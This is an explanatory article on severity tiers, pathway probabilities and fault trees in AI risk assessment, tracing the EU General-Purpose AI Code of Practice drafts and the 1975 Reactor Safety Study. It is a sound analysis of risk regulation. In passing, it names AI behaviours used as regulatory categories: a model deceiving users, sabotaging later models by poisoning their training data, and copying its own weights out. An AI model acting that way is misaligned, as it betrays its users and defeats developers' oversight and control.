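# Severity tiers and pathway probabilities in the analysis of systemic risk from AI

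## What severity tiers and pathway probabilities are

In risk analysis, a severity tier is a band on a scale of harm, for example ten to a hundred deaths, or more than a billion euros of damage. A pathway is a sequence of events that leads from a source of danger to a harm, and its probability is the chance that the whole sequence happens. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long used both kinds of estimate. In November 2024, the first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice called for both from developers of the most capable AI models.

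### Risk and systemic risk

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act (2024), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it is. Severity means how bad the harm would be, regardless of its likelihood. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 2014 guide for writers of safety standards, has almost the same wording, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls it the basis for many international standards on product risk. ISO 31000, a broader standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that this definition includes opportunities as well as losses, and prefers Guide 51's narrower one for safety work.

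The Act's definition leaves a good deal open. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no official method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its first impact assessment to its recent guidelines. One open question is which event's probability counts. A one in ten million chance that a single chatbot conversation causes harm looks negligible, but at that rate a billion conversations a year would produce about a hundred harmful ones. A provider that wants a low score can report the chance per conversation, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The unit for severity is also unsettled. Money works for damaged property but poorly for harm to free expression or democracy, so many scholars rank such harms on an ordinal scale (low, medium, high).

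Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly, as risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. The definition contains no figure for deaths, money or probability, and the level of capability it requires rises whenever a more capable model appears.

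### Three questions

Most quantitative work on risk goes back to three questions that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) set out in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each set of answers is a triplet of a scenario, a probability and a consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training course *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016) teaches the same triplet and adds a question from later practice about how confident the analysts are in their answers.

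Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. By this definition, an AI model's ability to write malicious software is a hazard. The risk also depends on who gets access to the model, what they try to do with it, and what obstacles they face.

They also distinguished frequency, a count from repeated trials, from probability, which they used to measure a state of knowledge. They defined probability values by comparison with a lottery, so that a probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of a thousand. This definition lets analysts assign probabilities to events that have never happened. A strict frequentist, who counts only observed events, would have to give an unprecedented AI-assisted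 attack a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that such a rule would reward providers for collecting little data.

Critics of early reactor studies objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that no such scenario had yet occurred. This reply is weaker for new AI models, because a model released last month has hardly any record of operating without surprises. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which proposes the systematic invention of adverse scenarios, holds that nobody can fully list even the relevant events for frontier AI.

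### Three kinds of tier

People use the word "tier" for bands on three different scales.

Tiers can sort outcomes by harm, models by capability, or systems by risk, which combines probability and harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, reserves "catastrophic" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are tiers of capability. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) uses tiers of risk, defined as categories of expected harm with responses fixed in advance. In its illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable.

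The same model can rank very differently on capability, harm and risk scales. A hypothetical model that can break into well-defended company networks without human help is at the top of a capability scale. The worst it could plausibly do is shut down a group of hospitals for a week, which is around the middle of a harm scale. Its developer keeps it on an isolated computer, where five vetted employees use it to test the company's own defences. If the isolation holds, the chance of outside damage in a given year is tiny, so the model is low on a risk scale. If the developer then publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run it. Its capability and worst plausible harm stay the same, but its risk band rises because thousands of people can now attempt an attack.

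In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticise AI companies for basing the thresholds in their safety frameworks on capabilities, which are only a source of risk. Caputo and colleagues also prefer risk bands, but they explain that companies use capability thresholds because capability tests are relatively simple to run and don't require an uncertain estimate of how likely misuse is.

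### Pathways and trees

Estimating that likelihood usually starts with a pathway. For example, a criminal group that wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom must find a vulnerable hospital, get into its network, gain administrator access, avoid detection and lock the systems.

An event tree starts from the first event, here an attempt, and works forward. The tree branches into success and failure at every step. If the group gives up at its first failure, five steps give six possible endings, and only one of them is a locked hospital.

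A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* describes the method as deductive. A University of Idaho textbook advises analysts to use a fault tree when they cannot otherwise obtain a probability for a branch of the event tree.

Fault trees join causes with AND and OR. Suppose that the group can get into the network with a stolen password, with probability 0.3, or through a flaw in the software. To use the software route, the group must find a flaw (0.5) AND, having found it, write a program that exploits it (0.6). AND multiplies the probabilities, so the software route works with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. OR adds the probabilities of the two routes and subtracts the chance that both work, which the sum counts twice. If the routes are independent,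 the group gets in with probability 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51.

The 0.6 is a conditional probability: the chance of writing the program given that the group has found a flaw. The general product rule for a pathway uses such probabilities throughout:

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

An analyst can replace the conditional probabilities with unconditional ones only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the probability of success at the next.

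### The formula, with an invented example

Murray and colleagues calculate risk from how often someone starts down a pathway, how probable the full sequence is and how much harm follows. With the starting rate split into attackers and attempts, the formula is:

Expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that all steps succeed × harm per success

All the numbers that follow are invented. Twenty criminal groups each make 0.5 attempts a year, so hospitals face 10 attempts a year. The pathway has the five steps above, with the same conditional probability at each. If successes arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number of successes per year.

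| Probability of each step | All five steps succeed | Expected events a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.31 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 7.8% | 0.78 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.7 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 3.3 | 96% |

At €10 million per locked hospital, expected annual harm is about €3 million in the top row and €33 million in the bottom one. An expert who says 0.5 and a colleague who says 0.8 disagree only moderately about any single step, but their totals differ by a factor of ten because the ratio of 1.6 between their estimates is multiplied across five steps. If each tier spans a factor of ten, that difference moves the result by a whole tier. Errors partly cancel when an analyst puts some steps too high and others too low, but they compound when experts consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate what AI models can do. Caputo and colleagues recommend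 safety buffers at the boundaries between tiers, with a larger buffer where measurement is poorer or the tier is higher.

### Baseline, uplift and residual risk

Criminals attacked hospitals before they had AI models, so only part of the total in such a calculation is due to the model. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system, and uplift is the change that the system makes. Suppose each step has a probability of 0.5 for groups without AI and 0.8 for the same groups with it. The baseline is then 0.31 events a year, and the uplift is about 3.0. Uplift can also enter through other terms of the formula. A model that left every step at 0.5 but led another 20 groups to attempt attacks would double the total to about 0.63 events a year.

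Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse help with two of the five steps, and the refusals work perfectly. Those two steps fall back to a 0.5 chance of success, the other three stay at 0.8, and the path succeeds 12.8% of the time, which leaves 1.3 events a year. Even if the model refused at every step, 0.31 events a year would remain, because the groups would work as they did before. Anyone who calls residual risk "low" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the total or only the part above the baseline.

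### Expected harm and the chance of exceeding a given harm

The formula gives an average. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers often define risk this way, as probability multiplied by consequences, with a result in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought the multiplication misleading and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. Two hypothetical systems show why. The first causes €10 million of damage every year. The second has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing €10 billion of damage, and otherwise causes none. Expected annual harm is €10 million for both, but the chance of losing more than €1 billion in a year is zero for the first and 0.1% for the second.

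Their remedy was the risk curve, which gives the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage. Curves hold more information than averages but are harder to rank. If one design has more small accidents and another has more large ones, their curves may cross, and then neither design is simply riskier. A regulator can set one point on the curve as a limit, such as a 1% chance per year of damage above €1 billion. Murray and colleagues intend their models to produce claims of that form.

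In law, the choice matters most for rare and extreme harms. Gasiola and colleagues show that a rule based on expected harm alone can class a very severe but very improbable harm as minimal. In their reading, the AI Act starts with severity, prohibiting some practices outright because of what they do to people's rights, and brings in probability afterwards, if at all. Severity tiers are useful on their own under this approach, because an analyst can assign a harm to a tier before anyone has a usable estimate of its probability.

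### Steps that share a cause

The most common mistake with the product rule is to multiply plain probabilities instead of conditional ones. In the table, every group was equally able. If instead half the groups are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.8, while the other half are clumsy and succeed with probability 0.2, the probability at each step, averaged over all groups, is still 0.5. Multiplying five of those gives 3.1%. The true figure is about 16%, the average of 33% for the skilled groups and almost nothing for the clumsy ones. It is five times as high because skill affects every step. A group that has passed the first step is probably skilled, so its chance at the second is 0.68, and by the fifth it is nearly 0.8. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct 16%.

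Safeguards can also share causes of failure. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on redundant lines. Because the valves are similar in design and manufacture and operate in the same environment, they are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates suggest. Reactor engineers call this common-cause failure. Two AI filters trained on the same data could likewise both let through the same cleverly worded request.

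An analyst's own uncertainty can also act as a shared cause. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that every step has a probability of 0.5 or that every step has a probability of 0.8. The expected number of events is 1.8 a year, and putting that average into 1 − e^(−n) gives an 83% chance of at least one. But only one of the two cases is true, so she should instead average their separate chances, 27% and 96%, which gives about 62%. Risk modellers therefore use Bayesian networks, which record how events depend on one another, and Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the model thousands of times with different inputs. Neither method corrects the error if the modeller draws each step's value separately and leaves out what the steps have in common.

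## What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but does not explain how. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to do so. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. The final text replaced the earlier severity tiers with capability tiers and allowed companies to express a risk estimate in a single word.

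### The first draft

The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a think-tank guide. Sub-Measure 9.1 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) asked providers to identify the pathways by which their model could produce each systemic risk, and the probability of the risk materialising through them. Sub-Measure 9.2 asked them to list the capabilities and other sources of risk that make a pathway possible, with an indicator for each. Sub-Measure 9.4 asked them to forecast when they would develop a model that triggered the indicators. A provider concerned about the hospital attack in the previous section might estimate the probability of the five steps, choose a score on a hacking test as its indicator,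 and predict when its models would reach that score.

Under Sub-Measure 9.3, providers were to use the severity tiers to sort "dangerous model capabilities, dangerous model propensities, and other sources of risk", rather than harms. A propensity is something a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users. The draft's list of other sources included the number of end-users and the ease of removing a model's safeguards. It is hard to see how a number of users could be "severe" in the AI Act's sense.

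The sub-measure also required at least one tier at which the level of risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Because risk includes probability, a provider would have had to judge likelihood to set this tier, even though the scale was named after severity. A later passage on the rigour of testing used the same phrase for tiers of systemic risks themselves.

In a box of open questions below the text, the drafters asked whether "severity" was the best word or whether it could cause confusion with the legal definition of risk. They also asked what the tiers should be, and whether a standard or consensus was already forming. They proposed no figures for deaths, money or probability.

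### Changes in the second and third drafts

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, replaced tiers of severity with "risk tiers". Providers could define these by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, the expected scale and type of use, or some combination. The drafters said they wanted to clarify the role of risk tiers, and elsewhere that capabilities are not risks in themselves. Where possible, providers were to place their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", so that the AI Office could compare one company's third tier with another's.

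The drafters now defined a pathway as a series of interconnected events, conditions or factors that lead to a risk, but they no longer asked for the probability of each pathway. Providers only had to estimate the level of each risk, in numbers or words. The drafters said they aimed to follow existing risk management standards without prescribing a process too rigid for general-purpose models.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) dropped the key performance indicators that had accompanied many of the measures. One of these, in the second draft, set a target for 100% of identified risks to have an unacceptable tier. The drafters noted that several of the deleted indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit the target without achieving its purpose.

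The drafters also removed the comparable scale, explaining in the *Third Draft* that it contradicted the freedom they had given providers to define tiers in different ways. The contradiction was real, but they could have restricted that freedom instead. They made tiers compulsory only for a short list of selected risks, after stakeholders objected that tiers might not suit the others. Stakeholders also told them that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, so providers would now forecast only when a model would have a dangerous capability, and no longer when it would reach a tier defined by the model's effects.

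In other respects the third draft was the most demanding of the four versions. It required providers to write at least one scenario for every selected risk, including the pathways to harm, and to justify each tier by relating it to a harmful outcome. Providers also had to give numerical estimates where possible and appropriate. The draft's example of such an estimate is the percentage chance that a provider's model will cause a stated loss in euros through a particular systemic risk.

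The same draft contained two partial examples of an unacceptable tier, which the drafters said they did not endorse. A model would reach the tier for cyber offence if it could completely automate attacks at the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. Before that point the provider would need security that met the RAND SL4 standard, and the drafters added that such security did not yet exist. A model would reach the tier for loss of control if it sabotaged the development of later models, for example by poisoning their training data. Tests could reveal the cyber ability before any attack takes place, but the loss-of-control tier is defined by an event, so a provider that waited to observe it would learn of the danger only after the sabotage.

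### The final wording of the tiers

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Measure 4.1 of its *Safety & Security Chapter* calls the tiers "systemic risk tiers" and requires providers to define them in terms of model capabilities. Providers may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics, but they can no longer define a tier by expected deaths alone, which the third draft allowed.

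All three drafts also required a tier at which the risk would be intolerable or unacceptable, at least without safeguards. The final text replaces this with a requirement for at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to define a higher one. The company itself now describes and justifies what level of risk is acceptable, separately from the tiers.

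The preference for numbers also disappeared. The chairs' statement on the day of publication doesn't explain the individual changes, citing only "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". One plausible reason for the emphasis on capability is that companies already worked that way. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observes that they typically compared test results with capability thresholds without then estimating risk.

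### From scenario to estimate

Every signatory must consider four risks, which the Code calls the specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first draft listed six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. Providers must also look for other systemic risks that their model could pose, using incident data, information about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office.

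Under Measure 2.2, providers develop scenarios for each risk they identify. The measure is one sentence long and says only that the number and detail of the scenarios should be "appropriate". A scenario for cyber offence might be a criminal group using the model to attack a hospital. A more careful provider would add scenarios with different attackers and targets, since a safeguard that stops amateurs may do little against a state.

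Measure 3.3 then requires risk modelling that builds on the scenarios and uses at least state-of-the-art methods. AI Frontiers reports that the Code defines risk modelling as a structured way to set out the pathways by which a model could give rise to a systemic risk. The Code therefore still includes the pathway analysis of Sub-Measure 9.1, but not the instruction to attach a probability to each pathway.

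CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that these steps feed into one another. If modelling shows that most amateur groups fail when they need administrator access, the provider has a reason to test whether its model can help with that step. The provider then uses the test result in its estimate. Without the modelling, the provider might run a general hacking benchmark and learn little about the step that limits the attackers.

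Under Measure 3.4, providers "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. The estimate can be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. The text gives three examples of acceptable formats:

- a one-word score, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"
- a matrix in numbers, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros

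Probability distributions are also acceptable. A matrix keeps probability and severity separate, as the AI Act's definition of risk does. A single word such as "moderate" is less precise and also combines the two, so a reader can't tell whether the harm is likely but minor or unlikely but disastrous.

The requirement to use state-of-the-art estimation methods may eventually limit this choice. If credible numerical models become normal for cyber offence, the AI Office could argue that a company that reaches "moderate" through informal discussion isn't using state-of-the-art methods. The company could reply that the Code lists a one-word score as an example, but that example concerns only how a company expresses its estimate and doesn't lower the standard for the work behind it.

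### Acceptance and safety margins

Measure 4.1 asks providers to explain how they use their tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable. For risks other than the four compulsory ones, a provider may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The provider also applies a safety margin. It has to allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that users will get around the safeguards, or that the tests missed part of the model's ability because the testers did not draw it out (under-elicitation). The third draft called for numerical margins where possible, but the final text only calls for appropriate ones.

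In a hypothetical example of a numerical margin, a company decides that a model reaches its upper cyber tier when it completes 70% of a set of simulated break-ins. Its new model completes 58%. Outside testers have usually scored 8 percentage points higher with the company's models than its own staff have, and better software tools tend to add another 6 points in the months after release. The company therefore adds a margin of 14 points to get 72%, and treats the tier as reached.

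If the risks are not acceptable, Measure 4.2 forbids the company to proceed. The company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. This rule is strong, but how much it constrains the company depends on the criteria for acceptable risk, which the company wrote.

The Code links the tiers only loosely to the risk estimates. A provider defines its tiers by what the model can do, and estimates risk in terms of probability and severity. The third draft required providers to be able to compare the estimates with the acceptance criteria. The final text says only that the decision must "take into account" the results of the analysis, which gives providers more discretion. A company could decide on the basis of the tier and its safeguards, report an estimate of "moderate", and never explain what estimate would have changed its decision.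 To prevent this, a company would have to make the estimate part of its acceptance criterion, which the Code permits but doesn't require. For instance, it could commit not to release a model in the upper cyber tier if the chance of €1 billion of damage in a year exceeds 1%.

### Forecasts of the next tier

For each risk that has tiers, Measure 1.1 requires the provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The provider must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

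These are predictions about capability, not harm. For example, a company might estimate a 50% chance of reaching its next cyber tier within nine months and a 90% chance within two years. Measure 1.1 also requires the company to describe the safeguards each tier would call for, so the AI Office could use the estimate to judge how soon the company will need stronger safeguards, but not how many attacks to expect.

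Forecasts of this kind can be checked against events sooner than estimates of rare disasters can. If a company repeatedly reaches tiers earlier than it predicted, the AI Office can give its next forecast less weight. A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. A company that expects to reach its next tier in nine months would therefore need to act on its forecast before the annual review.

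### Two ways to comply

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, release equally capable models with similar safeguards. Both have written and modelled scenarios for cyber offence, run good tests and concluded that the remaining risk is acceptable. Alder reports the risk as "moderate". Birch reports the following distribution for the damage that attackers using its model will cause in the EU in a year. The figures are invented.

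| Damage in a year | Probability of at least that much |
|---|---|
| €10 million | 40% |
| €100 million | 12% |
| €1 billion | 2% |
| €10 billion | 0.1% |

Measure 3.4 allows either format. The AI Office can learn from Alder's answer whether the company followed its own framework, provided the framework defines "moderate". It can also compare the answer with earlier ones. If Alder's last model was also rated "moderate" and the new one scores twice as high on the same tests, the office can ask why the rating hasn't changed. It can't tell whether Alder's "moderate" means the same as another company's, or how close it is to "high".

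Birch's answer supports more conclusions. The AI Office can see that Birch accepts a one in fifty chance of at least €1 billion of damage in a year, and can object that this is too high. It can calculate that expected damage is at least €42 million a year, even if every loss falls at the bottom of its band. Around 70% of that sum comes from the 2% of years with damage of €1 billion or more, which the office could not learn from the word "moderate". The office can also combine estimates from different companies. If ten providers each reported Birch's curve and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one model contributed to damage of at least €1 billion in a year would be about 18%. The real figure could differ, because the same criminals might use several of the models against the same flaw.

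Birch's numbers could still be wrong. Its analysts may have guessed at several steps, and a modest disagreement about each step can change the total by a factor of ten (see the table of step probabilities in the previous section). But their guesses are easier to check. If they forecast a 40% chance each year that damage would exceed €10 million, and it exceeded that amount five years in a row, then either the forecasts were too low or something with a probability of about 1% happened. Testing the billion-euro figure this way would take decades, and companies replace their models long before then, so the AI Office has to examine the reasoning behind that part of the curve.

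The AI Office should have supporting material from both companies. Before release, a signatory prepares a Model Report containing its risk modelling, its estimates, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory also justifies its decision that the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Alder therefore submits evidence along with its single word, and the AI Office could attempt its own estimate from that evidence.

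The report also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. This comparison shows how much the safeguards are supposed to reduce the risk. It doesn't measure uplift, which requires a baseline without the model. Measure 3.2 mentions human uplift studies, but only as one example of an evaluation method.

### The Code in practice

The Commission's list of signatories at the start of August 2025 included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission by other means that it does. According to the preamble to the third draft, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

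The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, a measure of total computation. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or supplement it with a measure of capability.

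The public sees only part of what signatories produce. The AI Office receives frameworks and Model Reports unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions, and treats them as confidential. Companies publish summaries "as necessary". The public frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic set capability levels, which a later section examines. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published an example framework as a template for a hypothetical developer (METR, 2025). It is based largely on the final Code and has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers, but METR cautions that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

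The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also fine it for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission sent requests for information in late August 2026, and such a request is the obvious way to find out what a company meant by "moderate".

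The AI Office's ability to examine the answers properly depends on its staff. In July 2025 the chairs recommended that its AI safety unit grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. Checking a numerical risk model with dozens of inputs takes specialists, and an office without enough of them might also find a one-word score more convenient.

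Incident reports could give it better evidence over time. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines according to what happened, counted from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
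| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The incident-reporting rules are the closest thing in the final text to a scale of harms, although they sort harms by type and urgency and do not distinguish one death from a thousand. Signatories must also report the chain of events that led to the incident, its root causes, and any pattern of near misses. Each report therefore describes a pathway that has actually occurred, and Measure 3.4 requires the signatory to take it into account in its next risk estimate.

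## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and its record

People who model AI risk often cite nuclear power as the industry where estimating the probability of accident pathways became normal practice. Murray and colleagues, for example, treat it as a precedent for using expert judgement and Monte Carlo simulation. The practice goes back to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed a team of about 60 people for three years. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reviewers later concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, but an accident in 1979 followed the kind of pathway that the team had ranked near the top.

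### How the team built its estimate

The team studied one pressurised-water reactor and one boiling-water reactor in detail, then applied the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running in the United States by about 1980. It began with initiating events, such as pipe breaks and "transients", which are disturbances that force a reactor to shut down. It expected a pipe break more than six inches wide once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a break of half an inch to two inches once in 1,000 years. Transients happened about ten times a year at each reactor.

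Event trees then set out which safety systems might work or fail after each initiating event. In principle the trees contained about 130,000 sequences. The analysts removed those that made no physical sense, which left about 650, and then those too improbable to affect the result, which left 78.

Most safety systems had never failed as a whole, so the team built fault trees that went down to parts with known failure rates, such as relays and valves. A typical tree had about 300 basic causes of failure. Reactors had not operated long enough to supply all the rates, so the analysts borrowed data from fossil-fuel power stations and chemical plants, and asked reliability specialists to adjust them for radiation and hot steam. The uncertainty range for most rates spanned a factor of 10 or 100.

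One pathway to a core melt starts when a plant loses power from the electrical grid, which happened about 0.2 times per reactor-year. The backup system that supplies cooling water must then fail (probability 0.00015), and the grid supply must stay off for more than about an hour (0.2). The product is 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, or six in a million per reactor-year. The backup system's failure probability is conditional on the loss of grid power. With grid power available, it would be only 0.00004, because some of the system's pumps are electric. Using that figure here would make the result almost four times too low.

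The team sorted the resulting releases of radioactivity into severity tiers for physical outcomes, with nine categories for the pressurised-water reactor and five for the boiling-water reactor. In the top category of the pressurised-water scale, a steam explosion throws about half the molten core out through the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. In categories 6 and 7, the core melts down through the floor and the soil traps much of the radioactivity. In the lowest two, the core doesn't melt.

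To allow for grading errors, the Reactor Safety Study gave each accident sequence a 10% chance of belonging to each neighbouring category. This raised the probability of category 6 from less than one in a million per reactor-year to six in a million, mostly because it now included a tenth of the much more common category 7. Assigning each AI scenario to a single tier risks understating the more severe outcomes, because a common scenario with even a small chance of turning out worse than expected may account for most of the probability of the tier above.

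Finally, the team combined the releases with weather records and census data to calculate curves of frequency against deaths:

| Deaths within about a year of the accident | Probability per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |

The team estimated later deaths from cancer separately. It estimated that the probabilities on these curves were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. For core melts of any size, its central estimate was 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. At the central estimate, 100 reactors would have a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

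These figures were higher than the industry expected. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the regulators had assumed that Rasmussen would confirm the customary figure of one in a million. They had also built their safety rules around large accidents, but the study estimated that in the pressurised-water reactor, the smallest class of pipe break would cause about seven times as many core melts as the largest.

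### Shared causes and human error

At every stage, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's team looked for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several components, and it found an important one in a pair of valves. The valves kept water at 2,250 pounds per square inch out of pipes designed for 600. If one valve stuck open, nobody could tell, so the reactor might run for years with only the other valve as protection. If the second valve then broke, the low-pressure pipes would burst outside the containment and the emergency cooling pumps connected to them would fail too. The team estimated the probability at four in a million per reactor-year, enough to make this failure the main contributor to large releases from that reactor. It calculated that testing the valves monthly would reduce that probability by a factor of about 20.

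Human error, testing and maintenance were important contributors to failure in roughly half the safety systems. For example, operators would have to realign the emergency cooling system by hand partway through an accident, and the chance of a mistake accounted for much of that system's probability of failure. The team had little data on such mistakes and relied partly on judgement.

The Reactor Safety Study relied on judgement even more when its analysts could not tell how strongly two failures were linked. In an earthquake as strong as the plant's design allowed for, each safety system had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and a core melt generally required two failures. The chance of both was 1 in a million if the failures were independent and 1 in 1,000 if the systems always failed together. The analysts took the geometric midpoint, about 3 in 100,000, and attached an uncertainty of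 a factor of 30 in each direction. They had no evidence that the midpoint was more likely than any other value in the range.

### The Lewis review

The commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had commended the methodology. The group had found no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but it was sure the team had greatly understated the uncertainty.

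Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, traced the narrow error bounds to inadequate data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and questionable statistical procedures. More simulation could not have solved the first two problems, because simulations use only the data and dependencies that analysts enter.

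The group also objected to the commission's executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with air crashes and other risks for which there were good statistics. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary, the group found that the executive summary described the report poorly, gave too little emphasis to the uncertainties and had lent itself to misuse. The commission disavowed the executive summary in 1979.

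In a later report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the contractor Science Applications, Inc. also judged the error bars too narrow, by a factor of 13, but concluded that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high. The company was not neutral, since it had helped calculate the study's event and fault trees.

### Three Mile Island and the ranking of pathways

On 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor lost cooling water as it would through a small pipe break. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

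At Three Mile Island, a transient, a small loss of coolant and human error combined to melt the core. Rasmussen's team had ranked all three as major contributors to risk. Wellock writes that the accident restored the study's credibility and that regulators began to apply its insights. The team had been less successful with the details, because it had mostly considered operators who failed to do something necessary, whereas these operators shut down much of a working safety system.

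The 1979 Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of accident pathways more than its estimate of the total core-melt frequency. US commercial reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implied about a 2% chance of a core melt by that date, and its upper bound implied about 11%. Either the industry was unlucky, or the true frequency at the time was nearer the upper bound or above it.

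The study team had judged fires a minor risk without calculating a probability. Then, in March 1975, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. After analyzing the fire, the team estimated that such fires would cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, or 20% of the figure for all other causes.

Near misses let analysts test individual steps in an accident sequence without waiting for a disaster. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later screened 19,400 reports of events at US plants from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors to possible core damage, 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked first and Browns Ferry second.

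### The worldwide record

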